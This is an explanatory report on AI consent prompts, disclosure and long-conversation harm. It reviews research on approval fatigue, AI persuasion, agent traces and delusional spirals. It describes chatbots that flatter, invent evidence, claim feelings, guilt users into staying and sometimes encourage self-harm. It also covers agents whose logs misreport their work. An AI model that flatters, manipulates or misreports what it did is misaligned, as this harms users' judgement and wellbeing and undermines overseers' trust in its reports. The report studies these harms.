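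If a user withdraws consent to memory, software can delete the memory at once, provided it also deletes summaries made from it. Removing one conversation's influence from a finished model is much harder, so when developers ask for consent to training, they should explain that withdrawal applies only to future training. Neither form of consent covers other people whose information appears in the conversation, such as the landlord whose letters the tenant pasted in.

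Users' approvals can become training data, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that this could create a feedback loop. If a company counts approvals as signs of success, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident, easily skimmed requests that invite even less scrutiny. This loop is hypothetical, but it is a reason to keep users' clicks on permission prompts out of training unless someone has checked that the approved actions were right.

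### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The August post announced that an automated reviewer would replace most prompts by default, so Anthropic had an interest in showing that prompts work badly. An earlier Anthropic post put the approval rate at 93%. Readers cannot tell from these two figures whether users became less careful, the agent proposed better commands or the mix of prompts changed.

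Users who approve 97% of prompts may still be reading them carefully. If 2 of every 1,000 prompts concern a harmful command, a user who refuses only those two approves 99.8%, and a user who approves everything without reading approves 100%. That difference of 0.2 percentage points is hard to detect when people refuse 3% of prompts for all sorts of reasons, such as preferring another command. To measure attention, researchers need to plant errors, as Anthropic did in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, most of whom approved a dangerous command.

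The rate also leaves out everyone who has stopped seeing prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow-rule, which lets certain shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for a whole programming language, such as Python. A rule that allows anything written in Python barely restricts an agent, just as a rule that allows any letter written in English would barely restrict the tenant's assistant. 62% of users had bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off.

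These figures are better evidence of a problem than the 97%, because they show people taking deliberate steps to avoid being asked. They are consistent with the research Michael and Roesner cite, in which users grant too much when prompts overwhelm them. But some of these choices are reasonable. A developer whose agent runs in a sandbox risks little by turning prompts off, and the figures do not distinguish her from someone who does so on a machine with customer data.

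Developers often reject a plan because they would rather solve the problem another way, so the 39% rejection rate for plans doesn't measure how often they catch problems either. It does show that users of the same product readily say no when they have an opinion on the question and a change still takes little work.

### Steps, batches, plans and standing rules

Even when each prompt describes its step exactly, the steps may look harmless one at a time. An assistant might ask to read a tenant's bank statement, then to create a link to it, then to post the link in a residents' group. The tenant can understand the third request only by remembering the first two. The software can help by including the earlier steps in the prompt, so that the third request reads "post a link to your bank statement where 80 neighbours can open it".

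With batches, the agent finishes a logical unit of work and the user reviews all of it together. Mitchell and colleagues suggest presenting the work as a diff, which shows what was there before and what has changed. Related changes are easier to judge side by side, provided the system has not yet applied them.

A plan comes before any work and concerns the goal, which the user usually knows better than the agent does. But it only predicts what the agent will do. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later behaviour. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that boundaries stay in place when the agent changes its plan. The software can turn an approved plan into limits, such as only these two photos, only this recipient and only until Friday, and ask the user again when the agent tries to go beyond them.

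Standing rules let users decide even earlier. Yan tested them with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action separately, and another had a model review the actions. The last group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

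The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group that set them blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer unwanted actions than the group that approved everything separately. By the study's counts, about 60% of the unwanted actions went through under rules and about 40% under separate approval, with the automated reviewer in between. People set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then mostly approved the actions when asked. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, 133 had a user's approval and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The group that set rules did not reliably save time once Yan counted the minutes spent setting them.

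This result complicates the case for asking less often, since people who saw fewer prompts did not answer them more carefully. But the three designs differed in several ways at once, so Yan does not attribute the result to any single feature. A simulated day is also too short to show fatigue that builds up over months. The practical lesson for designers is to make "never" easy to choose, so that someone setting up an assistant when she has time to think can rule out publishing private files altogether, rather than pick "ask" and have to decide when she is busier.

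### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Another approach makes people think before they can agree. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick judgements at the moment of decision. Their 199 participants looked at photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time.

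In the ordinary designs, participants immediately saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation. One version added a note when the AI was unsure. The forcing designs made participants decide first and then revise, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The results below cover only the questions the AI got wrong.

| Design | Identified the right ingredient | Followed the AI's error |
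|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 48% |
| No AI | 49% | Not applicable |

Forcing reduced the harm from bad advice but did not remove it, since people without any AI still did far better on the questions where the AI was wrong. Across all questions, people did about equally well with the forcing designs and the ordinary ones, and better with either than alone. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no strong reason to prefer deciding first over a simple delay.

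Users rated the forcing designs as more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they tended to do worst with the designs they liked and trusted most. The average differences in liking and trust between the two types of design were small and not statistically significant, but a company that chooses its prompts by user ratings could still end up with the less protective design. The benefit of forcing was also larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, a gain that could be due to chance.

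The method carries over to decisions where the user knows something the assistant does not, although choosing ingredients is different from giving consent. Before showing the tenant a draft that agrees to a plumber's visit on Thursday, the assistant could ask which days she will be at home. She would then remember that she is away on Thursday, and the software could compare her answer with the draft. The assistant should keep such questions for the few decisions that are hard to reverse.

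### When the system that asks is persuasive

Consent also has to be voluntary, which by Beauchamp and Faden's test means that no one has used influence to engineer the outcome. Giving good reasons passes this test, as when a doctor recommends an operation. The test is harder to apply when the party asking is much better at arguing than the person answering.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured the size of this advantage in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

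The human persuaders included ordinary survey workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters and professional canvassers. Most of them competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The AI systems moved opinions further than every group did, beating the ordinary workers by 8.2 points and the debaters by 4.6. 43 of the debaters did not improve significantly after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them.

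The AI lost its advantage when the researchers made it match the debaters' message length and writing speed. It then tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across conditions, persuasion rose with the number of claims, and inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones. Participants whose partner had made more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied.

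The fourth experiment comes closest to a consent prompt because it ended in a decision about money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and a conversation with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. Among the people the researchers reached again, the shift in political opinions had also shrunk, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months.

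The researchers had instructed these systems to persuade, and the participants were paid volunteers with little at stake. An assistant that asks to share a folder normally has no such instruction. But a shop's assistant may well have been told to sell, and an agent trained on approvals could learn to argue for them. In the follow-up, the persuasion mostly wore off, which is a specific worry for consent because users may still be bound by a payment or a signed lease after they are no longer persuaded.

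Designers can keep most of the model's arguments out of the request by having software fill in a short, fixed form, to which the model adds only one line of reasons with a source. This leaves the model little room to make as many as 37 claims. Anthropic withholds the agent's own messages from its automated reviewer so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision, but a human user has usually read the whole conversation before the prompt appears. A short form cannot undo the conversation's influence, and even the slowed-down AI argued as well as a coached debater. For large or irreversible commitments, a day's delay gives the user time to hear from someone other than the assistant, and a right to cancel protects her if she changes her mind after that influence fades.

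## Telling users what the system is, what it did and how it may mislead them

Consent requests appear only when users have a decision to make. The rest of the time, users depend on being told that they are talking to an AI, what the agent did, and how the system tends to err. Each of these disclosures serves a different purpose and fails in a different way, so a product can handle one well and still leave its users badly informed.

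| Disclosure | Usual form | Purpose | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system is | A label or an opening message | People can decide whether to talk to a machine and how far to trust it | Most users already know, and knowing changes little |
| What the agent did | A list of steps or a summary | The user can find mistakes and undo them | Long lists go unread, and short ones can hide the mistake |
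| How it may mislead | A standing line such as "can make mistakes" | The user can discount doubtful answers | The line applies equally to every answer |

### That the user is talking to an AI

Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, the provider of an AI system meant to interact directly with people must design it so that they are told they are dealing with an AI. The notice must be clear and accessible and appear no later than the first interaction (European Commission, *Article 50*). Providers can leave it out where the AI is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The Commission's Q&A, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, says this exception should be read narrowly.

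The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The only grace period is for a separate duty in the same article, to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form. Systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to comply with that duty. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), detailed guidelines will apply only once the Commission has formally adopted them in every official language.

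Article 50 also protects people other than the assistant's user. If the tenant's agent writes to a letting agency by itself, the agency's staff are dealing with an AI too. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* explains that, under the draft guidelines, an agent should disclose that it is an AI wherever its provider cannot reliably predict whether it will interact with a person. But the duty covers only direct interaction, in which the AI itself communicates with no human in between. On that reading, a reply that the agent sends by itself probably needs a notice, but one that the tenant checks and sends as her own probably doesn't.

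An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. The reviewer must have relevant knowledge and examine the substance of the text. The Commission does not accept a spell-check as review.

An AI label can only inform people who do not already know they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with the same campaign chatbot, which argued for a policy. One group saw no notice, and another saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat. A third saw the same label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its aim.

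Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a notice and by 13.1 with the label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It rose by only 6.3 points when the instructions were displayed. The label didn't reduce the rise in support, even though 98% of those who saw it remembered it. In every group, at least 98% knew they had talked to an AI. In the group without a label, almost 30% wrongly remembered seeing one.

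Telling people the chatbot's purpose therefore had a much larger effect than telling them what it was. A shop could write "This assistant has instructions to recommend our own insurance" above the chat. It has little reason to do so voluntarily, since the participants who read the instructions also judged the campaign more harshly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures of purpose to be binding and open to audit, because a company could otherwise misstate the chatbot's purpose. They also warn that the effect may weaken as people get used to the notices. Their experiment tested a single short conversation about politics, on topics they chose because people's views on them are easy to shift.

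### Whether to repeat the reminder

Laws in New York and California now require certain chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. According to McCann FitzGerald's *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on Transparency Obligations*, a notice shown only once may be insufficient under the draft guidelines, which mention periodic reminders where users may form emotional ties. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, recommends repeating the notice during use, especially for vulnerable users.

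Someone who read a notice in January may be using the system very differently by June, and a child or a confused person may never have understood the notice. *Ensuring Safety, Ethics, and Efficacy* (Rizzo and Mozgai, 2025) summarises an expert panel's advice on healthcare chatbots, which treats disclosure as a matter of informed consent. For example, a patient who thinks a nurse is reading her messages has not agreed to confide in software.

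In a February 2026 opinion paper, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute the assumption that reminding people they are talking to a chatbot makes them less attached to it. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* reports their argument. Studies repeatedly find that people in relationships with chatbots know the chatbot isn't human and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge them or gossip, and confiding deepens attachment. Reminding them that it is not human could therefore make them more attached.

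They also think reminders can hurt users. An isolated user may already be sad that her only source of support is not a person, and a notice during a painful conversation reminds her of this. In the most extreme case they describe, a user may want to leave this reality to join the chatbot, a wish that appeared in the last message of a young person who died by suicide. WUWM (2026), a Milwaukee public radio station, reports a concern that reminders may also prompt intimate disclosures, which lack the legal protection of a conversation with a doctor or lawyer.

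Other research supports the premise that users can know a chatbot is not human and still feel attached to it. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of relationship science, calls this state "dual consciousness". But evidence of this state does not show that a reminder makes a distressed user worse. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo infer that risk from related studies and call for research on when to send reminders and when to pause them. The case for repeating reminders has not been tested directly on attached users either.

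Until someone runs that test, it is probably safest to fit disclosure to the moment in the conversation. An assistant can give the notice at the start, keep a small permanent label on the screen and always answer truthfully when someone asks what it is. An automatic "I am not human" is a poor reply to a user who has just written that nobody else listens to her.

An assistant's ordinary behaviour can also mislead users about what it is. If it claims to have had a hard day, it contradicts its label as an AI. In a three-week study described in the relationship review, a chatbot's disclosures about itself led people to disclose more and feel closer to it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, recommends that companions never express jealousy, neediness or distress when a user leaves, which removes a false impression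 without interrupting anyone.

### What the agent did

Agents usually disclose their actions in a trace, which lists planned steps, actions and reasons, often with screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether traces help people find errors. Its three studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser, and each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

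In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and could watch, interrupt and correct the agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer. In a simpler task, ordering a pizza, the one failure occurred when a participant read and believed a log that listed three items in the basket when there were only two.

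Participants found the traces long and repetitive, so the second study tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the steps, a text with clickable citations, and a "specification", which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants identified 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. The displays were tested on different tasks, so these figures are weak evidence for ranking them. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed little except the process.

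In the third study, 12 new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. They judged four with the ordinary trace and four with a new interface, which added a specification that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant step and screenshot. The counts in the first two rows below follow from the published percentages and averages.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
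|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface did not help people catch any more errors. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because nobody using it rejected a right answer. People who missed an error were more confident with the new interface that there was none, so in daily use they would presumably be less likely to look again. With so few participants, the time saving could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence is barely distinguishable from chance. Participants could also search the web and redo the task themselves, which may have narrowed the gap between the two designs.

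The researchers suspect that the green ticks marking requirements as complete added to the false confidence. They added the ticks by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a step that the trace wrongly recorded as done still got a tick. A designer can avoid this by filling in the report from records outside the model wherever possible. For the pizza order, that would mean reading the basket's contents from the restaurant's site.

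Participants also wanted to know what the agent had assumed and what it had failed to find. Suppose the tenant asks her assistant for the cheapest van for moving day. A useful report might read:

> Cheapest van found for Saturday 14 March: $62 from Dockside Vans.
>
> Done: I compared three firms. I have not booked anything.
>
> Assumed: the weekday price also applies on Saturday. The site doesn't say.
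>
> Not found: the deposit.
>
> [Open Dockside's price page]

She can check the one doubtful assumption in a minute, whereas she would have to search for it in a list of thirty page visits. But the agent can only report assumptions it recognises, so an empty "Assumed" line should not reassure her much.

Some traces also include the model's written reasoning. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite research showing that such explanations may not match the process that produced the answer. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. A summary of a model's reasoning cannot be more reliable for users than the reasoning itself. Software can still record which messages an agent sent, which files it changed and how much it spent, without relying on the model's explanation.

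### How the system tends to err

Most assistants warn users about errors in one line near the text box. A post on the Oxford Uehiro practical ethics blog questions whether "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is a sufficient warning. The line is true, but it gives users no reason to doubt one answer more than another. A better warning describes the direction of the error. Sycophancy, for example, pushes answers towards what the user already believes.

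Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, modelled how far this can carry someone who reasons perfectly. Their simulated user follows Bayes' rule: after each reply, she multiplies her odds on a belief by how much likelier that reply is if the belief is true than if it is false. She starts at even odds on a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

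1. The user voices an opinion at random, in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the true answer and a 40% chance of pointing to the false one.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply makes whatever claim best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to invent the evidence.
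4. The user updates her belief and begins the next round with it.

A parameter, π, sets the share of sycophantic replies. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements of roughly 50 to 70% for leading models. The chatbot has no goal of persuading the simulated user, but each sycophantic reply makes her more likely to repeat the same opinion, which can prompt another sycophantic reply. A conversation counts as a catastrophic delusional spiral if she becomes at least 99% sure of the false answer within 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π.

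The first simulated user naively took every reply as impartial, so each reply shifted her odds by a factor of 1.5 (60% divided by 40%), and a surplus of 12 misleading replies took her past 99% confidence. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. The rate was significantly higher even when only a tenth of the replies were sycophantic, and it reached 50% when all of them were. To separate the effect of flattery from that of falsehood, the researchers also tested a chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of what the user had said. It caused some spirals too, but fewer at every level of π above zero.

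### Two partial remedies

Restricting a sycophantic chatbot to real evidence reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them, because this "factual" sycophant still chooses which piece of evidence to mention. In the model, when the user voices the false belief, an impartial reply supports it 40% of the time. A factual sycophant has two pieces of evidence and can support the belief whenever at least one of them does, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). Once about 42% of replies are sycophantic, a user who firmly holds the false belief will hear more true evidence for it than against it. An assistant that cites its sources can mislead in the same way.

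The other remedy is to warn the user. A small example, separate from the simulation, shows how much a warning can do. The tenant thinks there is a 50% chance that her landlord is trying to force her out. She raises the suspicion five times, and the assistant agrees each time. Suppose that, when replying honestly, the assistant would agree two thirds of the time if the suspicion were true and one third of the time if it were false. If she takes every reply as honest, each agreement doubles her odds, so five raise them from even to 32 to 1, or about 97% certainty.

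Now suppose she believes that half of the replies are automatic agreement. She then expects agreement with probability

- ½ + ½ × ⅔ = 5/6 if the suspicion is true
- ½ + ½ × ⅓ = 2/3 if it is false

Each agreement now multiplies her odds by only 1.25, but five of them still raise her odds to about 3 to 1, or 75%. If all five replies were automatic, they contained no evidence and she should have stayed at even odds. Her caution removed most of the error, but some remained because she still counted every reply as weak evidence.

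She could do better by using the pattern of replies to estimate how many are automatic. If she starts by treating every share of automatic replies, from none to all, as equally likely, five agreements take her to about 1.8 to 1, because an unbroken run of agreement is itself a sign of flattery. All these figures also assume that the five replies are separate evidence. If the assistant is repeating one judgement in different words, they should count as a single reply. Users may need to be told this as much as they need any warning about flattery, since asking the same system again can feel like getting a second opinion.

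The informed user in Chandra and colleagues' simulation knows how the chatbot chooses its replies but not how often it flatters, so she estimates both the truth and the share of replies that are sycophantic. Her rate of spiralling was much lower than the naive user's at every level of sycophancy, but still significantly above the impartial baseline when 10 to 50% of replies were sycophantic. Beyond 60%, her rate declined because she quickly noticed the flattery and stopped learning from the chatbot.

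Combining the two remedies also did not eliminate the risk. For an informed user, a factual sycophant was even more effective than one that invented evidence, probably because selective truths leave fewer signs of flattery. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a result in economics where a prosecutor can raise a judge's conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

### What an ideal reasoner can tell us about real users

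The paper's title covers two very different risks. The naive user reasons perfectly from a false assumption about the chatbot, and her rate of spiralling can reach 50%. The informed user's assumptions are right, which puts a mathematical limit on her errors. If she starts at even odds and updates correctly, she can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. If it happened more often, her 99% confidence would not be justified. In this model, knowing how the chatbot behaves removes most of the danger.

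Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining increase is small in some cases, but argue that small rates matter at scale. They quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who pointed out that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. The residual risk is therefore worth taking seriously, but the simulation doesn't show that one in a thousand real users will spiral, because its rates depend on numbers the researchers chose for plausibility.

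The paper describes the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people can resist. Real users probably resist less well, because they forget what they have read, get tired and enjoy agreement. In studies the paper cites, some people who noticed a chatbot's sycophancy became more sceptical, while others considered it valid or even welcome. Two men whose spirals newspapers reported in detail came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but carried on, whereas an ideal reasoner would at least have discounted the replies.

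But real users also have protections that the model leaves out. The simulated user hears only from the chatbot for 100 rounds, while the tenant can ask her sister or reread the landlord's letters. The simulated user also starts at even odds, so a naive user needs only 12 more supporting replies than opposing ones to reach 99%. If she had started with a one-in-a-million chance that she had discovered a new law of physics, she would need 46 more. Chandra and colleagues report that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowers the rates but leaves the pattern the same. A person who ignores most of what a chatbot tells her is even safer, although this is poor reasoning by the model's standards.

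The model is therefore best read as a counterexample to two common assumptions, that only careless or irrational people spiral and that accurate answers or a warning would be enough to stop them. It cannot show how often real conversations follow this course, or how much of the harm comes from factors it omits, such as sleeplessness or isolation.

Designers can use a warning to suggest a way around step 3, in which the chatbot chooses its reply after hearing the user's opinion. Once the tenant has raised her suspicion several times, the assistant could write: "I've agreed with you about this five times, but I've only heard your side. Would you like to see how the letters look to someone who doesn't know your view?" If she accepted, the software would send the letters to a fresh copy of the model, without the conversation or any stored memory of it, and ask a neutral question. The copy may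 have its own biases, but it can't adjust its answer to suit an opinion it hasn't been given. Chandra and colleagues instead recommend reducing sycophancy in the model itself, which would also protect users who ignore every warning.

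## Protecting users' psychological stability in long conversations

Suppose a tenant has talked to her assistant every night since January. She started with a leak, moved on to her suspicion that her landlord wants her out, and by June she tells the assistant things she no longer tells her sister. Perhaps no single message in those five months harmed her, so a safeguard that inspects messages one at a time may find nothing to stop. A fresh copy of the model, which has not seen these conversations, can give her an independent reading of her landlord's letters, but only if she asks for one.

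### How the harm builds up

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines how such conversations develop, using logs collected from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations. The researchers defined 28 behaviours of users and chatbots, used a language model to look for them in every message, and checked a sample of 560 messages by hand.

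In the logs, the chatbots often agreed with users and flattered them. They restated what the user had said in 36.3% of their messages, and in 37.5% they attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation. Often they did both at once, extending a user's remark and calling it unusual and important. The user then responds to a grander version of their own idea, and the chatbot's next reply can make it grander still.

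Chatbots' claims to have feelings add to users' attachment. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, a chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations also continued more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. The analysis cannot show whether romance keeps people talking or whether people who are already absorbed are more likely to become romantic.

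Chatbots are always available, which removes the usual interruptions to a conversation. A friend who hears the same suspicion every night eventually objects, changes the subject or goes to bed, while a chatbot keeps answering at any hour. Some companion apps also make it harder to leave. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises an audit in which five of six apps answered users' goodbyes with manipulative replies, such as appeals to guilt, and these replies increased engagement.

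The hours spent this way leave less time for other people, including those who might have told the tenant that her landlord's letter looked routine. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through less human interaction. Loneliness may also lead people to use chatbots, so the influence can run in both directions.

### Delusion, dependence and self-harm risk

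These processes can lead to three different harms, and a user can suffer one without the others.

| Harm | How it appears | What a helpful reply does | How the reply can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusion | A fixed belief that contrary evidence does not change, for example that the chatbot has awakened | Declines to confirm the belief and brings in facts from outside the conversation | Blunt contradiction may drive the user to a more agreeable chatbot |
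| Dependence | Distress at being without the chatbot, or use that crowds out sleep, work and people | Claims no feelings and supports the user's other relationships | Sudden coldness may hurt someone who has few other contacts |
| Self-harm risk | Thoughts of suicide or self-injury | Acknowledges the pain, discourages self-harm and points to help | A scripted refusal may feel like rejection |

A designer who treats suicide risk, delusions and dependence as one problem will get some replies wrong. Acknowledging painful feelings is appropriate when a user mentions suicide, but if the pain comes from a belief that the neighbours are spying on her, the same warmth can confirm the belief. Warmth that helps a user through a bad night may also lead her to rely on the assistant every night.

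*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) cites OpenAI's estimates that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in their messages and 0.15% express suicidal planning or intent. With 700 million weekly users, as in July 2025, that would be about 490,000 and 1.05 million people. Many of them were probably unwell before they used ChatGPT, and the estimates do not show how many it made worse.

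### Why an approval prompt does not help

An approval prompt has no action to block in the tenant's nightly conversations, because the assistant isn't sending emails or moving money. The assistant could ask before each reply whether she wants to continue, but each reply is harmless enough by itself, and she would say yes.

Approval also relies on the user to notice that something is wrong, but here the conversation is changing her judgement. In January she might have refused an offer to compile a dossier on her landlord's motives, but by June she would probably accept it gladly. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports of harm and found a loss of insight in 40.5% of them, meaning that the person no longer recognised that something was wrong.

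The useful decisions therefore have to be made elsewhere: the company can decide how its model replies, the user can set limits while she is well, and another person can step in.

### What the logs and the self-reports can support

The chat logs contain 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots acknowledged the user's feelings in 66.2% of these cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9%, they encouraged or facilitated self-harm. One participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. The chatbots discouraged violence in response to only 16.7% of the 82 messages about harming others. The paper gives two incompatible figures for how often they encouraged violence, 17% in the text and 33.3% in a chart.

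Moore and colleagues recruited people who already believed a chatbot had harmed them and did not compare their logs with those of ordinary users, so flattery may be just as common in conversations that end well. Most of the chats (81%) were with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The automated marking matched the majority human judgement 77.9% of the time overall, but agreement was barely better than chance for one behaviour, a chatbot misrepresenting its abilities. The researchers checked every message marked as suicidal or violent by hand, so those counts are more reliable.

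The 185 reports cover more people in less detail. The Human Line Project, a support group, collected them through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Affected people wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90. Raters with clinical experience found descriptions of delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the belief. The most common theme, in 47 of the 102, was a belief that the AI was conscious. Across all 185 reports, 56.8% mentioned isolation, 33.0% the breakdown of a relationship and 16.8% the loss of a job. Four of the second-hand reports described a death by suicide.

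These percentages describe people who chose to fill in a form about harm. They cannot show how common harm is, because nobody knows how many users were harmed and did not report it, or how many were fine. They also cannot show that chatbots caused the harm, since some of these people might have become ill without one. The details depend heavily on who wrote the report. An earlier psychiatric diagnosis appears in 54.7% of first-hand reports but only 8.9% of second-hand ones, whose form did not ask about it.

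In most of the 86 dated reports, the harm began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released an overly sycophantic update to GPT-4o and introduced memory across chats. Morrin and colleagues mention both but warn that the cluster may only reflect growing use. The form also opened in August 2025, when events of that spring and summer were fresh in people's minds.

The logs and the reports are not fully independent evidence, because the Human Line Project, whose chief executive co-wrote the paper on the 185 reports, also passed logs to Moore and colleagues. Some people may therefore appear in both studies. Both sources are still useful for learning what severe cases look like, which designers need to know to write tests.

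### Trials on loneliness and dependence

Randomized experiments can show causation, but so far they have studied much milder use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

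*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports a trial whose preregistered questions were about voice and topic. At equal daily use, people who used either voice ended slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. People given personal topics ended slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than people who chose their topics freely. The better-known result is about length of use. People who used the chatbot longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But the researchers did not assign the length of use, which averaged about five minutes a day and ranged from one minute to almost 28, so people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one at all made people lonelier.

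Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied a chatbot's warmth directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They found a direction corresponding to relationship-seeking in the internal activations of Llama 3.1, an open model. They added or subtracted multiples of this direction to make five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and self-disclosing. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

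The warm versions left users sadder when conversations ended than the cold versions did, by 6.0 points out of 100, and made them feel more understood, by 10.3 points. Users did not find the warm versions more helpful, but they did find them more engaging, by 11 points in the first conversation and only 4 by the twentieth. Users' attachment to the warm versions, measured by sadness at parting, grew while the appeal of those versions declined. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve psychosocial health.

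Users found moderately warm models the most appealing and were most attached to them. The median model released in 2025 was moderately warm, at an estimated 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. Companies that train models on users' immediate ratings will tend to favour moderate warmth, because users like it more at first than they do a month later.

A smaller trial gives reason not to call all regular use addiction. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, 183 people chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the AI companion.

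These trials show that a chatbot's style can cause attachment in ordinary adults after short sessions, but none tested what happens when someone, like the tenant, writes for hours each night while losing touch with her friends.

### DelusionEval: replaying real conversations to other models

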